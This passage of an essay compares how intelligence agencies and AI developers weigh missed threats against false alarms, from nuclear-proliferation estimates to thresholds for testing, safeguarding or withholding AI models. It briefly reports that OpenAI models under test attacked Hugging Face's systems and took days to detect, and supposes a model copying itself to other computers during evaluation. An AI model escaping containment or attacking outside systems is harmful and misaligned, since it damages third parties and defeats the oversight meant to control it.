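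*Misunderestimation* (2006), an earlier paper by Alexander Montgomery and Adam Mount, is harder to reconcile with Bollfrass's count. Montgomery and Mount studied American estimates of 16 of the 25 states thought to have tried to develop nuclear weapons. They found that overestimates were much more frequent than either underestimates or correct estimates, and they attribute this mainly to the influence of policy. Most of these overestimates presumably exaggerated a real programme's progress, since all 16 states were thought to have tried to build a bomb. Bollfrass, by contrast, found that agencies more often underestimated progress.

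The two studies may differ partly because they counted different things. Montgomery and Mount catalogued failures state by state, while Bollfrass counted all the estimates that met his rules, including uneventful ones. An agency that was right about a country nine times and badly wrong once would be 90% correct in his count but appear as a failure in theirs. This could explain why the studies disagree about how often the agencies were right, but not why they disagree about whether the errors were mostly overestimates or underestimates. Someone would have to score the same documents under both sets of rules to settle that.

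The best evidence so far suggests that American agencies too often expected additional states to seek the bomb, except in the 1960s. The evidence conflicts for programmes already under way.

### How officials judge uncertainty in general

Officials also make many quick judgements that no agency reviews. Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, surveyed 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than 40 NATO allies and partners, who were attending military education programmes. Each official read 30 to 40 statements, such as "NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined", and estimated the probability that each was true. The survey produced more than 60,000 judgements.

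The officials were badly overconfident. Statements they thought 90% likely to be true were true only 57% of the time, and statements they thought 10% likely were true 32% of the time. About two-thirds of them would have scored better by answering 50% to every question. They were even more overconfident when forecasting events than when judging current facts.

Overconfidence can cause both missed threats and false alarms. A government that acts only when it considers a threat at least 20% likely will do nothing if an official puts the probability at 10%, even if threats given that estimate turn out to be real 32% of the time. If it requires a probability of 75% for a more drastic step, it will take that step on an estimate of 90%, even if threats given that estimate are real only 57% of the time.

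Friedman also found that people leaned towards false positives, meaning false statements that they believe. In one experiment, he asked some officials to estimate the chance that the armed group Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and others to estimate the chance that ISIS had killed more. The average answers to the two questions should add up to 100%, but across 280 such pairs of questions the total averaged 110%. He suggests that people find it easier to imagine why a statement might be true than why it might be false.

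This bias raises the estimated probability of whatever statement the question contains, whether or not it describes a threat. An official may give too high a figure when asked how likely it is that Iraq has hidden weapons, but also when asked how likely it is that Iraq has disarmed, and the second error would make a missed threat more likely. The experiment is therefore not evidence that officials fear missed threats more than false alarms. Friedman advises analysts to compare several explanations at once, such as whether Iraq's aluminium tubes were for centrifuges, rockets or something else.

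By contrast, David Mandel and Alan Barnes (2014) scored 1,514 forecasts by Canadian government analysts who covered the Middle East and found them accurate and, if anything, underconfident. Events the analysts rated as likely happened more often than their probabilities implied, and events they rated as unlikely happened less often.

The Canadian analysts had an easier task in some respects. Tetlock and Mellers (2014) point out in *Judging political judgment* that 96% of the analysts' forecasts looked less than a year ahead, and that the analysts answered more than half of the questions almost perfectly. Predicting whether a government will fall this month is much easier than predicting whether a country will have a nuclear weapon in ten years.

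The analysts also knew they would be held accountable for their forecasts, and they specialised in the region. Friedman's officials answered questions alone and quickly, on a wide range of subjects chosen by someone else. An agency can also avoid a firm prediction when its analysts are unsure. Miller excluded 54 statements, about a fifth of the total, because their wording was too vague to test.

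Friedman therefore presents his results as a measure of officials' intuitions rather than of finished intelligence. Review by colleagues may remove some of the bias, but it can also strengthen an assumption that everyone shares. Leaders sometimes act on intuition anyway. Friedman notes that senior members of the Bush administration assumed, without much study, that American forces could easily stabilise Iraq.

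The right correction depends on which way a group errs. Officials who spent two minutes reading about their predecessors' overconfidence gave better answers, almost entirely because they became more cautious. The same warning would probably make the Canadian forecasts worse. In *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence*, Mandel and Tetlock (2018) worry that general warnings against overconfidence will only shift thresholds and leave decision-makers with less informative assessments.

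### The cases compared

In the table, "no ratio" means that nobody can infer an error-cost ratio from the institution's conduct.

| Case | Estimate | What was true | Response | Cost | Weighting that conduct suggests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missile gap, 1957–61 | Up to 500 Soviet ICBMs by mid-1961 | 4 | Probably a larger American missile force | Some unneeded weapons, perhaps a Soviet build-up | Misses much worse, but no ratio |
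| Soviet ICBMs, 1964 | 400–700 by mid-1970 | 1,371 | Critics demanded a rival estimate | Little | No ratio; analysts misread Soviet aims |
| Soviet biological weapons, 1980s | About a tenth of the real programme | 65,000 staff | No new American smallpox vaccine order until 2000 | Greater exposure to an attack that never came | No ratio; evidence was poor |
| Yellow rain, 1981 | Soviet toxins used in South-East Asia | Very probably false | Public accusation | Some lost credibility | Low threshold for a protest, but no ratio |
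| Iraq, 2002 | Chemical and biological weapons and a nuclear programme | No stockpiles or active programmes | Invasion | 281,000–315,000 violent deaths; about $2.9 trillion, including Syria | No useful ratio; officials claimed near-certainty |
| Smallpox in Iraq, 2002 | Even odds that Iraq's weapons programme included it | No evidence that it did | About 490,000 Americans vaccinated | 58 cases of heart inflammation; three deaths, cause unproven | No ratio; officials gave no probability of attack |
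| North Korea, 2002 | Uranium plant by mid-decade | Real ambition; plant seen in 2010 | Oil shipments stopped | Plutonium for about six bombs | No ratio; some officials wanted to end the deal anyway |
| Syrian reactor, 2007 | A reactor (high confidence) for weapons (low confidence) | Very likely a reactor | United States declined to strike; Israel struck | No visible harm from American caution | High American threshold for a strike, but no ratio |
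| Ukraine, 2021–22 | Russia would probably invade | It invaded | Public warnings, which several allies doubted | Some risk to intelligence sources | No ratio; the allies disputed the forecast |
| Iran, 2026 | Agencies: no rebuilding of enrichment. Trump: a bomb within two weeks | Intentions unresolved; two weeks very unlikely | War | Thousands of deaths; $48.3 billion in American military costs | No ratio; Trump claimed near-certainty |
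| Tokai plant, 1994 | 69 kg of plutonium unaccounted for | Mostly stuck in equipment | Clean-out and new equipment | $100 million | Low threshold for rechecking; a ratio needs a base rate |
| Claude Opus 4, 2025 | Weapons threshold not ruled out | Unresolved | Stricter safeguards | Some blocked requests and extra computation | Precaution, but no ratio |
| GPT-6 Astra, August 2026 | Critical cyber rating not ruled out | OpenAI confirmed the rating | Tighter security and paused work | Delay and monitoring | Precaution, but no ratio |
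| Hugging Face, July 2026 | OpenAI thought its test was contained | Its models attacked another company | Investigation and stronger controls | A breach of that company's systems | No ratio; OpenAI misjudged its models |

The IAEA comes closest to revealing how much worse it considers a missed threat than a false alarm, because it publishes target error rates. The test its advisers recommended has a cut-off about halfway between the two curves, like the middle one in the country example. If one plant in 1,000 has lost material, inspectors using this test would start checking at a probability of about 0.1%. That threshold makes sense if missing a diversion is 999 times as bad as checking a plant unnecessarily. If one plant in 100 has lost material, the ratio is 99. The IAEA hasn't published a base rate, so its ratio is unknown.

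### Blame, price and who paid

Although the ratios are mostly hidden, the cases suggest some reasons institutions moved their thresholds. One is blame for the last failure. Missing Iraq's progress towards a bomb before 1991 made analysts more willing to believe in 2002 that it had weapons, and being wrong in 2002 probably made the CIA more careful about Syria.

British and American agencies failed to predict India's nuclear test of 1974, partly because they assumed India would not use foreign-supplied technology for an explosion. After the test, they similarly overestimated how much India wanted nuclear weapons. Later that year, American analysts judged that India would probably arm itself and might already be doing so, but India did not decide to build an arsenal until 1989. Bollfrass thinks the agencies were partly compensating for their failure, though they also expected India to keep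 advancing at the same pace and to enter an arms race with Pakistan.

Public blame is a poor guide to how well an agency performs. Bollfrass notes that inquiries and journalists investigate failures and rarely examine ordinary estimates that proved right. Tetlock and Mellers add that standard accuracy scores penalise overprediction and underprediction equally, while the public usually punishes an analyst more for missing a big event than for a false alarm. An analyst who missed a world war could not expect praise, even if every other forecast was right. But institutions can become more accurate instead of responding to blame by moving their threshold for raising an alarm. After 1958, the American agencies reduced their false alarms about nuclear proliferation without missing a larger share of the real cases.

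The harm a response could do also mattered. Bush approved smallpox vaccinations on an even chance that Iraq's programme included the virus, but would not bomb Syria's reactor without a firm judgement that it was part of a weapons programme. A false alarm can even be useful if the response to it does little harm. In 1965 a committee led by Roswell Gilpatric, a former deputy secretary of defence, warned President Johnson that if India and Japan responded to China's first nuclear test by building their own bombs, Egypt, Israel, Pakistan, West Germany and others would follow.

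The CIA was much less worried, and Schneider thinks the committee's forecast was too pessimistic. Johnson nevertheless made an agreement with the Soviet Union a priority, which led to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. The United States had to be willing to give up a plan for joint nuclear forces that some European allies wanted, but it did not have to fight a war. The treaty may be one reason the forecast did not come true.

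The wars in Iraq and Iran are only apparent exceptions, because leaders claimed to be nearly certain of both threats and so never had to defend going to war over a small probability.

Much of the harm fell on people who had no say in the decision. American and British service personnel made up less than 2% of those who died violently in Iraq. A government that counts only its own country's losses will set a lower threshold for war than one that counts everyone's. Suppose a false alarm does 10 units of harm, 2 of them to the country that acts, and a miss does 40, all to that country. If the government counts all the harm, a miss is 4 times as bad as a false alarm and the threshold is 20%. If it counts only the harm to its own country, a miss is 20 times as bad and the threshold is about 5%.

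The opposite can happen when the people asked to act would themselves be harmed if the alarm proved false. This may help explain why the operator at Tokai resisted a clean-out and why so few health workers received the smallpox vaccine.

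## Should AI assessors weight the errors the same way?

The right weights for a miss and a false alarm depend on how much harm each error would do, so the weapons cases don't settle what weights an AI assessor should use. People who study AI disagree about that harm and about whether the assessor or somebody else should choose the weights. Philosophers of science were already debating who should choose in the 1950s.

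### The case for raising more alarms

Katja Grace, who researches the future of AI, uses the story of the boy who cried wolf to defend frequent warnings. If losing the flock is 100 times as bad as turning out for nothing, it is worth accepting up to 99 false alarms to stop one attack. The villagers would then turn out 100 times, including once for the real wolf, and those trips together would be as bad as losing the flock. This corresponds to a decision threshold of about 1%.

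The boy in the fable was lying, but Grace objects that people now accuse others of crying wolf for honest warnings about dangers that didn't materialize. Someone who correctly warns of a 1% danger will usually see nothing happen. If one unfulfilled warning ruins a reputation, people who see a real but unlikely danger will keep quiet and save their credibility for a threat that everyone can see.

In a modern version of the fable, the boy shouts that there is a 5% chance of a wolf. The villagers come running, find nothing and call him an alarmist. Only some of them come the next day, and on the third day nobody does, and a wolf eats them all. But if the chance really was 5% a day, there was a 90% chance that no wolf would come on the first two days. Suppose a villager had started out thinking that the daily chance was equally likely to be 5% or 0.1%. After two quiet days, she should still have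 thought there was a 47% chance that the boy was right. After 60 quiet days, she should have lowered this to about 5%.

Therefore, only a long record of unfulfilled warnings can discredit someone. Grace wants people to collect such records and score them. This is difficult when a warning is about one event that may be decades away. In 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, predicted that AI would become smarter than people within 5 to 20 years, so nobody can call that prediction wrong before 2043.

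The case for a high error-cost ratio is strongest if nobody could recover from a miss. When American agencies underestimated Soviet missiles in the 1960s, the United States had time to respond. *The Closing Window* (2026) examines how future events could leave governments unable to restrain AI development even if they wanted to. A government that missed such a danger could not correct its mistake later.

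Grace's calculation assumes that the people who respond to an alarm value the flock as highly as the person who raises it. A shepherd might consider losing the flock 100 times as bad as a wasted trip, while his neighbours consider it only ten times as bad. If each alarm has a 5% chance of being real, the expected benefit of responding is five times the effort for the shepherd, but only half the effort for his neighbours. Even if the neighbours understand the probabilities, they may stop coming after 20 false alarms, and then nobody will help if the 21st alarm is real.

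Governments and AI researchers may differ in the same way. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed pacing the development of AI. According to GZERO Media's *AI will kill us all. Or it won’t*, President Trump rejected the idea because the United States might lose its lead over China. Someone who worries about losing that lead will require a higher probability of catastrophe before slowing down.

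So far, there is little sign that people have stopped listening to warnings about AI. That same month, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Fortune (2026) contrasts the huge response to his resignation with the muted reaction when Hinton left Google in 2023 and when two senior researchers left OpenAI in 2024, and attributes much of the difference to the public mood, including opposition to data centres. This is a weak test of the cry-wolf effect, though, because nobody had shown that the earlier warnings were false.

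A very high ratio can also make the evidence irrelevant. Homeland Security Newswire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* objects that almost any sacrifice seems tolerable once human extinction is considered, although the severity of an outcome is little evidence of its probability. If extinction is a million times as bad as a pause in AI development, a pause is justified whenever the probability of extinction exceeds one in a million. No existing test of an AI model could show that the probability was lower than that, so a person with this ratio would always call for a pause.

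The article recommends the example of the physicists who asked in 1942 whether an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere. Hans Bethe, Emil Konopinski and others calculated that the air would lose energy faster than the reaction could release it, and the first test went ahead three years later. AI developers can be as serious as these physicists were, but they can't use the same method because no known equations predict what a future model will do.

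### The harm that false alarms do

Critics of AI warnings think assessors overlook much of the harm from false alarms. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that drastic measures against an uncontrollable superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turned out to be a more ordinary technology.

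One such measure is nonproliferation, which means limiting who can build or obtain powerful models. In a 2026 essay, also for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they call nonproliferation brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint. If somebody leaks a powerful model, the policy fails. They would rather strengthen defences throughout society, for example by fixing vulnerable software, which would help no matter who had the model. If they are right, a false alarm also diverts money and attention that governments could have put into those defences.

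Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, argues in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* that warnings of imminent artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches humans at most mental tasks, backfired. The people who gave them hoped to slow AGI's development, but Marcus says they sped it up by giving AI companies free publicity and helping to convince the White House that the technology was vital to national survival. He also thinks the warnings drew attention away from present harms such as cybercrime and fake pornography, and could leave people unwilling to listen when AGI does arrive.

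Marcus wants society to work much harder on AI safety, so he isn't dismissing the danger to protect the industry. But he doesn't show how much these warnings contributed to the race. Companies were also advertising their own models, and governments had military and economic reasons to want them. Some of his evidence that the warnings were premature is also weaker now. In summer 2025 he pointed out that language models could not reliably follow the rules of chess, but a year later OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems. His argument about publicity doesn't depend on this evidence, because even a true warning can attract investors.

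Other critics say that many warnings can never count as false alarms. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complain that the AI safety community has no standard argument or single accepted text for them to answer. A prediction of disaster that specifies no date or early signs can do harm for years without ever being counted as an error. They run Mechanize, a company that works on automating jobs with AI, so they have an interest in the outcome, but that doesn't weaken the point about untestable predictions.

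This is a good reason to count all the harm a false alarm can do, but it doesn't show that false alarms are worse than misses. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that they cannot be certain of their predictions and have not tried to assign them probabilities. A reader who gave them a 10% chance of being wrong would still need to know how bad it would be to have prepared for the wrong future. Most of the harm they describe comes from drastic responses, so someone could accept their criticism and still favour modest precautions.

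Their opponents can add that false alarms may already get plenty of weight in politics. A company that loses sales because of an unnecessary rule knows it and can complain, while the future victims of a missed danger don't know that they will be harmed.

### Warnings between rival laboratories

A warning may have even less effect when it comes from a competitor. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, a mathematical study from 2026, describes two rival laboratories, each with a private system for detecting danger. Each must decide whether to begin a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other. A laboratory gains ground in the race if it persuades its rival to slow down, so the rival may suspect it of exaggerating.

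Suppose a laboratory thinks there is a 10% chance of a serious danger before its rival issues a warning. It expects an honest rival to warn in 80% of cases when the danger is real and in 10% of cases when it is not. A warning from such a rival should raise the estimate to 47%. But if the laboratory expects the rival to warn in 50% of cases when the danger is not real, and still in 80% when it is, the same warning should raise the estimate only to 15%. If the laboratory acts only when its estimate is above 20%, it would act on the honest rival's warning but not on the other.

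In the 2026 model, each laboratory may set its threshold for acting too high because it fears losing its position, so that even compelling warnings fail to produce joint action. The study's term for this is a "hysteresis trap", after hysteresis, the tendency of a system to stay in one state after the conditions that led to it have changed.

The model also implies that a laboratory can destroy trust in everything it shares by disclosing only the evidence that makes a danger look severe, even if it does so because it thinks misses are much worse than false alarms. A rival is most likely to believe a warning when it can nearly check the evidence for itself. Unfortunately, a warning would give the most time to prepare when only the leading laboratory could see the danger, which is when rivals would find the evidence hardest to check.

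*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) offers some experimental support for the idea that fear of losing affects safety. It reports that people's position in a simplified race and their opponent's behaviour affected how safely they played. The researchers found these effects in unplanned analyses. The players also risked losses only for themselves, whereas a real developer could harm many other people, so their choices may be a poor guide to how companies would behave.

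Even a real disaster might not slow the race to build advanced AI. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a "warning shot", a limited accident that makes developers expect more damage from the technology. A developer that trusts itself more than its rival may respond by hurrying. Suppose it thinks there is a 5% chance of catastrophe if it wins the race and a 10% chance if its rival does. If the accident raises its estimate of a catastrophe's damage from 100 units to 1,000, the expected harm it would prevent by winning rises from five units to 50. In this model, a warning shot helps only if it leads governments to change the rewards, for example by making developers pay for the harm they cause.

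Real rivals have so far been less suspicious in public than the rivals in the models. GZERO Media reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk quickly supported Amodei's proposal. But praising a rival's proposal is easy, and the models are about whether companies would give up a lead.

### Whether the assessor should choose the weights

The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that scientists cannot avoid weighing errors. No evidence proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. He says this decision depends on how serious a mistake would be. We should want much stronger evidence before accepting that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of poison than before accepting that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

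Rudner also asked how high a probability the scientists who built the atomic bomb had required that it would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had consciously faced the question in that form. He thought scientists who ignored such choices would still make them, but haphazardly, and that being objective meant stating those value judgements precisely.

Rudner argued that scientists can't avoid judging whether the evidence is good enough by just reporting a probability and letting others decide whether it is high enough. To report that the probability is 5%, he said, a scientist must accept the hypothesis that it is 5%, and that also requires such a judgment.

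Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, drew the opposite conclusion from Rudner's argument. Suppose a laboratory tests a batch of polio vaccine for live virus. A doctor who wants to inoculate children needs to be surer that it is safe than a vet who wants to inoculate pet monkeys. If the scientist accepts the hypothesis that the vaccine is safe, his standard may be too low for the doctor, and if he rejects it, his standard may be too high for the vet. Applying the strictest standard to everyone would be wrong for the less demanding uses. The scientist should therefore give both the same probability that the vaccine is safe, or make a separate decision for each use.

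Jeffrey answered Rudner's other point by arguing that scientists need not accept hypotheses about probabilities either. He admitted that his view had serious problems. It needed a satisfactory theory of how evidence supports a hypothesis, and it looked nothing like ordinary science, in which textbooks state laws without giving their probabilities. He thought these problems might even be fatal to his view, but that they did not make Rudner's right.

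Jeffrey's example applies to AI models. A single verdict that a model is "dangerous" has to serve a developer choosing its safeguards, a government considering a ban and a hospital deciding whether to use it. If assessors gave a probability instead, each could apply its own threshold. Tetlock and Mellers have the same purpose in proposing that analysts supply numbers and elected officials choose the weights.

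*Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), by the philosopher Heather Douglas, showed why this division of labour is difficult. It examined studies of whether dioxins, a group of industrial pollutants, cause cancer in rats. The researchers had to weigh errors long before they had a result to report, for example when they chose a level of statistical significance. A stricter level produces fewer false alarms about the chemical but misses more real harm. Larger experiments would reduce both errors, but even a two-year study of 200 rats cost roughly $3 million.

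The researchers also had to decide what counted as a tumour. In 1978 scientists at Dow Chemical published a study in which they found liver tumours in 20 of 50 female rats given ten nanograms of dioxin per kilogram of body weight a day. In 1980 a pathologist working for the US Environmental Protection Agency looked at the same slides and found tumours in 27. In 1990 seven pathologists re-examined the slides at the request of the paper industry and found tumours in nine. They disagreed so much about individual slides that they settled the classifications by majority vote.

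Pathologists will miss more real tumours if they classify every doubtful growth as harmless, and raise more false alarms if they classify every one as a tumour. They could not avoid the issue by examining the slides without knowing the doses, because the higher doses had visibly damaged the livers. These choices affect the cancer rate for dioxin that is reported to regulators. Douglas thinks values should help scientists decide how much evidence to require, but that wanting something to be true is never evidence for it.

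People who test AI models make similar choices when they decide how to mark a half-correct answer about a virus, whether to count a refusal as inability, and how long to keep trying for a better answer. In the novice trial, the AI group's advantage at growing cells just missed the usual standard for statistical significance, so a slightly looser standard would have made it a positive finding.

This weakens Jeffrey's proposal but doesn't defeat it. The pathologists could have reported that between 9 and 27 rats had tumours, depending on how one counted doubtful growths. AI testers could likewise publish results with doubtful answers marked both ways. Readers would then see some of the weighting and could replace it with their own, though they could not undo every choice the testers made.

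Jeffrey's proposal is harder to apply to the largest AI risks, because nobody knows how to calculate their probability. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at around 10%. Big Technology's *It's Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* calls such figures guesswork that looks mathematical only because it is written as a percentage. That criticism is fair when someone treats 10% as a measurement. But a person who refuses to give a number must still decide what to do, and will act on a probability that nobody else can examine.

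### A separate threshold for each response

Jeffrey also suggested making a separate decision for each use of the evidence. An AI developer can do this by setting a threshold for each possible response, as nuclear inspectors do when they recheck a plant's measurements before accusing anyone.

Suppose missing a dangerous ability would cause a loss of 1,000 units. If the danger is not real, more testing would waste one unit, extra safeguards 20, and withholding the model 250. The formula then gives thresholds of about 0.1% for testing, 2% for safeguards and 20% for withholding. If the probability of danger is 5%, the developer should keep testing and add safeguards but still release the model.

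This approach works without precise probabilities. Every estimate between 2% and 20% leads to the same decision, so two assessors who estimate 4% and 15% don't need to resolve their difference. People who disagree about how bad a miss would be may also agree on part of the response, as the table shows.

| Response | Cost if the danger is absent | Threshold if a miss costs 50 | Threshold if a miss costs 1,000 | Threshold if a miss costs 100,000 |
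|---|---|---|---|---|
| More testing | 1 | 2% | 0.1% | 0.001% |
| Safeguards | 20 | 29% | 2% | 0.02% |
| Withholding release | 250 | 83% | 20% | 0.25% |

At a probability of 5%, someone who puts the harm of a miss at 50 would only test the model, while someone who puts it at 100,000 would both test and withhold it.

Some participants in the real debate agree in this way. The Korea Times' *AI's risks are no reason for panic* (2026) argues that expert opinion does not show that extinction is likely, but still recommends that developers disclose dangerous capabilities confidentially and that governments pay for testing and better cyber defences. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* takes more seriously the danger from AI that automates its own development, but recommends measures that would cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if that danger proved unlikely.

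*Radical Optionality* proposes that governments prepare to regulate AI before deciding whether to do so, by building strong institutions with flexible powers and the information they need. Taxpayers would bear most of the cost, and AI companies would face almost no burden, though some companies would probably dispute that. This preparation could make sense even if the probability of danger is very low.

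A response that prevents only part of the harm needs a higher threshold, as does a strike that destroys only part of an arsenal. If testing had only a 50% chance of revealing a real danger in time, the threshold for testing would double to about 0.2%.

The developer should compare withholding the model with releasing it under safeguards, as well as with doing nothing. Suppose the safeguards would prevent 80% of the harm. A real danger would still do 200 units of harm if the developer released the model. Withholding would prevent that harm if the danger was real and waste an extra 230 units if it was not, so the threshold for withholding would rise from 20% to about 53%. If the safeguards prevented only 20% of the harm, the threshold would be about 22%. Much of the disagreement about withholding a model is therefore about how well its safeguards work.

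Responding in steps also takes time. A developer that begins with testing assumes it will have time to do more if the results are bad. If a model could copy itself to other computers during the tests, or if governments might soon lose their ability to restrain AI, waiting for better evidence could amount to missing the threat. The developer should then count the risk of delay as a drawback of starting with tests.

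Small precautions can also add up to a large burden. Fifty that each impose five units would together impose as much as withholding the model, even though each could look reasonable on its own. An assessor should therefore check the combined burden of the precautions and set a date for reviewing them.

### How the costs differ between weapons and AI

The threshold formula is the same for AI as for weapons, but several of the losses are different. A developer can remove a safeguard or release a withheld model, while a government cannot undo an invasion. If withholding a model for a year would waste 250 units, withholding it for a month might waste only 21, and the threshold would fall from 20% to about 2%. But the shorter delay would be worthwhile only if the developer could use the month to learn something or fix the problem.

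Time lost to a delay cannot be recovered. A patient may have needed a drug during that time, and a laboratory may not regain a lost lead. Laws are also usually harder to reverse than a company's decisions, so a government considering a permanent rule should require a higher probability of danger before acting than a developer considering a short pause.

An unnecessary arms build-up can frighten an adversary into building more weapons. A developer that restricts its own model gives a foreign rival little reason for fear, so this kind of false alarm is less harmful. A false alarm about somebody else's AI could be much more dangerous. The European Leadership Network describes a proposal called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, under which the threat of pre-emptive sabotage would deter states from pursuing dominance in AI. A state following this policy might overestimate a rival's project and attack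 it, causing harm similar to that of a mistaken air strike.

More accurate information would not always make such a race safer. In the model in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, states that discover they are far apart compete less, but states that discover they are close cut safety drastically to win. Making capabilities public reduces the overall risk in the model unless winning is very decisive. An assessor who corrects an exaggerated estimate of a rival's lead might therefore calm both sides or make them race harder.

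Developers also sell the products they assess, while intelligence agencies generally do not. GZERO Media argues that AI companies gain from making their models seem all-powerful before selling shares to the public. In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) compares AI companies with the tobacco companies, whose executives decided in 1953 to answer evidence of harm by asking for more research. He thinks AI companies instead avoid regulation by flooding the debate with possible future dangers.

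Big Technology argues that the warnings aren't marketing, because warnings encourage politicians to seek pauses that would hurt the companies' revenue and share sales. It adds that employees who speak out may gain book deals and new jobs, although this doesn't make their warnings false. But a company could benefit from a vague warning about future AI and suffer from a specific finding about the model it is about to sell, and so have a motive to exaggerate the first danger and underestimate the second.

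No single correction to a developer's estimates can account for both motives. An outsider can learn more from what a company gives up, and a company gives up far more by pausing its own training than by publishing an essay. But it might have paused for another reason. Independent testers with enough access could check the specific finding directly.

The harm from a miss also depends on how the developer releases the model. If customers use it on the developer's computers, the developer can add safeguards later or shut it down. Once the developer publishes the weights, anyone can keep a copy, and the developer can't recall those copies.

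In the earlier example, a miss did 1,000 units of harm. Suppose a developer that keeps the weights private would notice misuse and stop it after a tenth of that harm. A miss would then do 100 units of harm, and the threshold for withholding the model would be about 71%. If the developer published the weights, a miss would do the full 1,000 units of harm, and the threshold would be 20%. A developer that saw a 40% chance of danger could therefore reasonably offer the model to customers but refuse to publish its weights. However, this depends on noticing the misuse early, and OpenAI took several days to discover that its own models had probably attacked Hugging Face.
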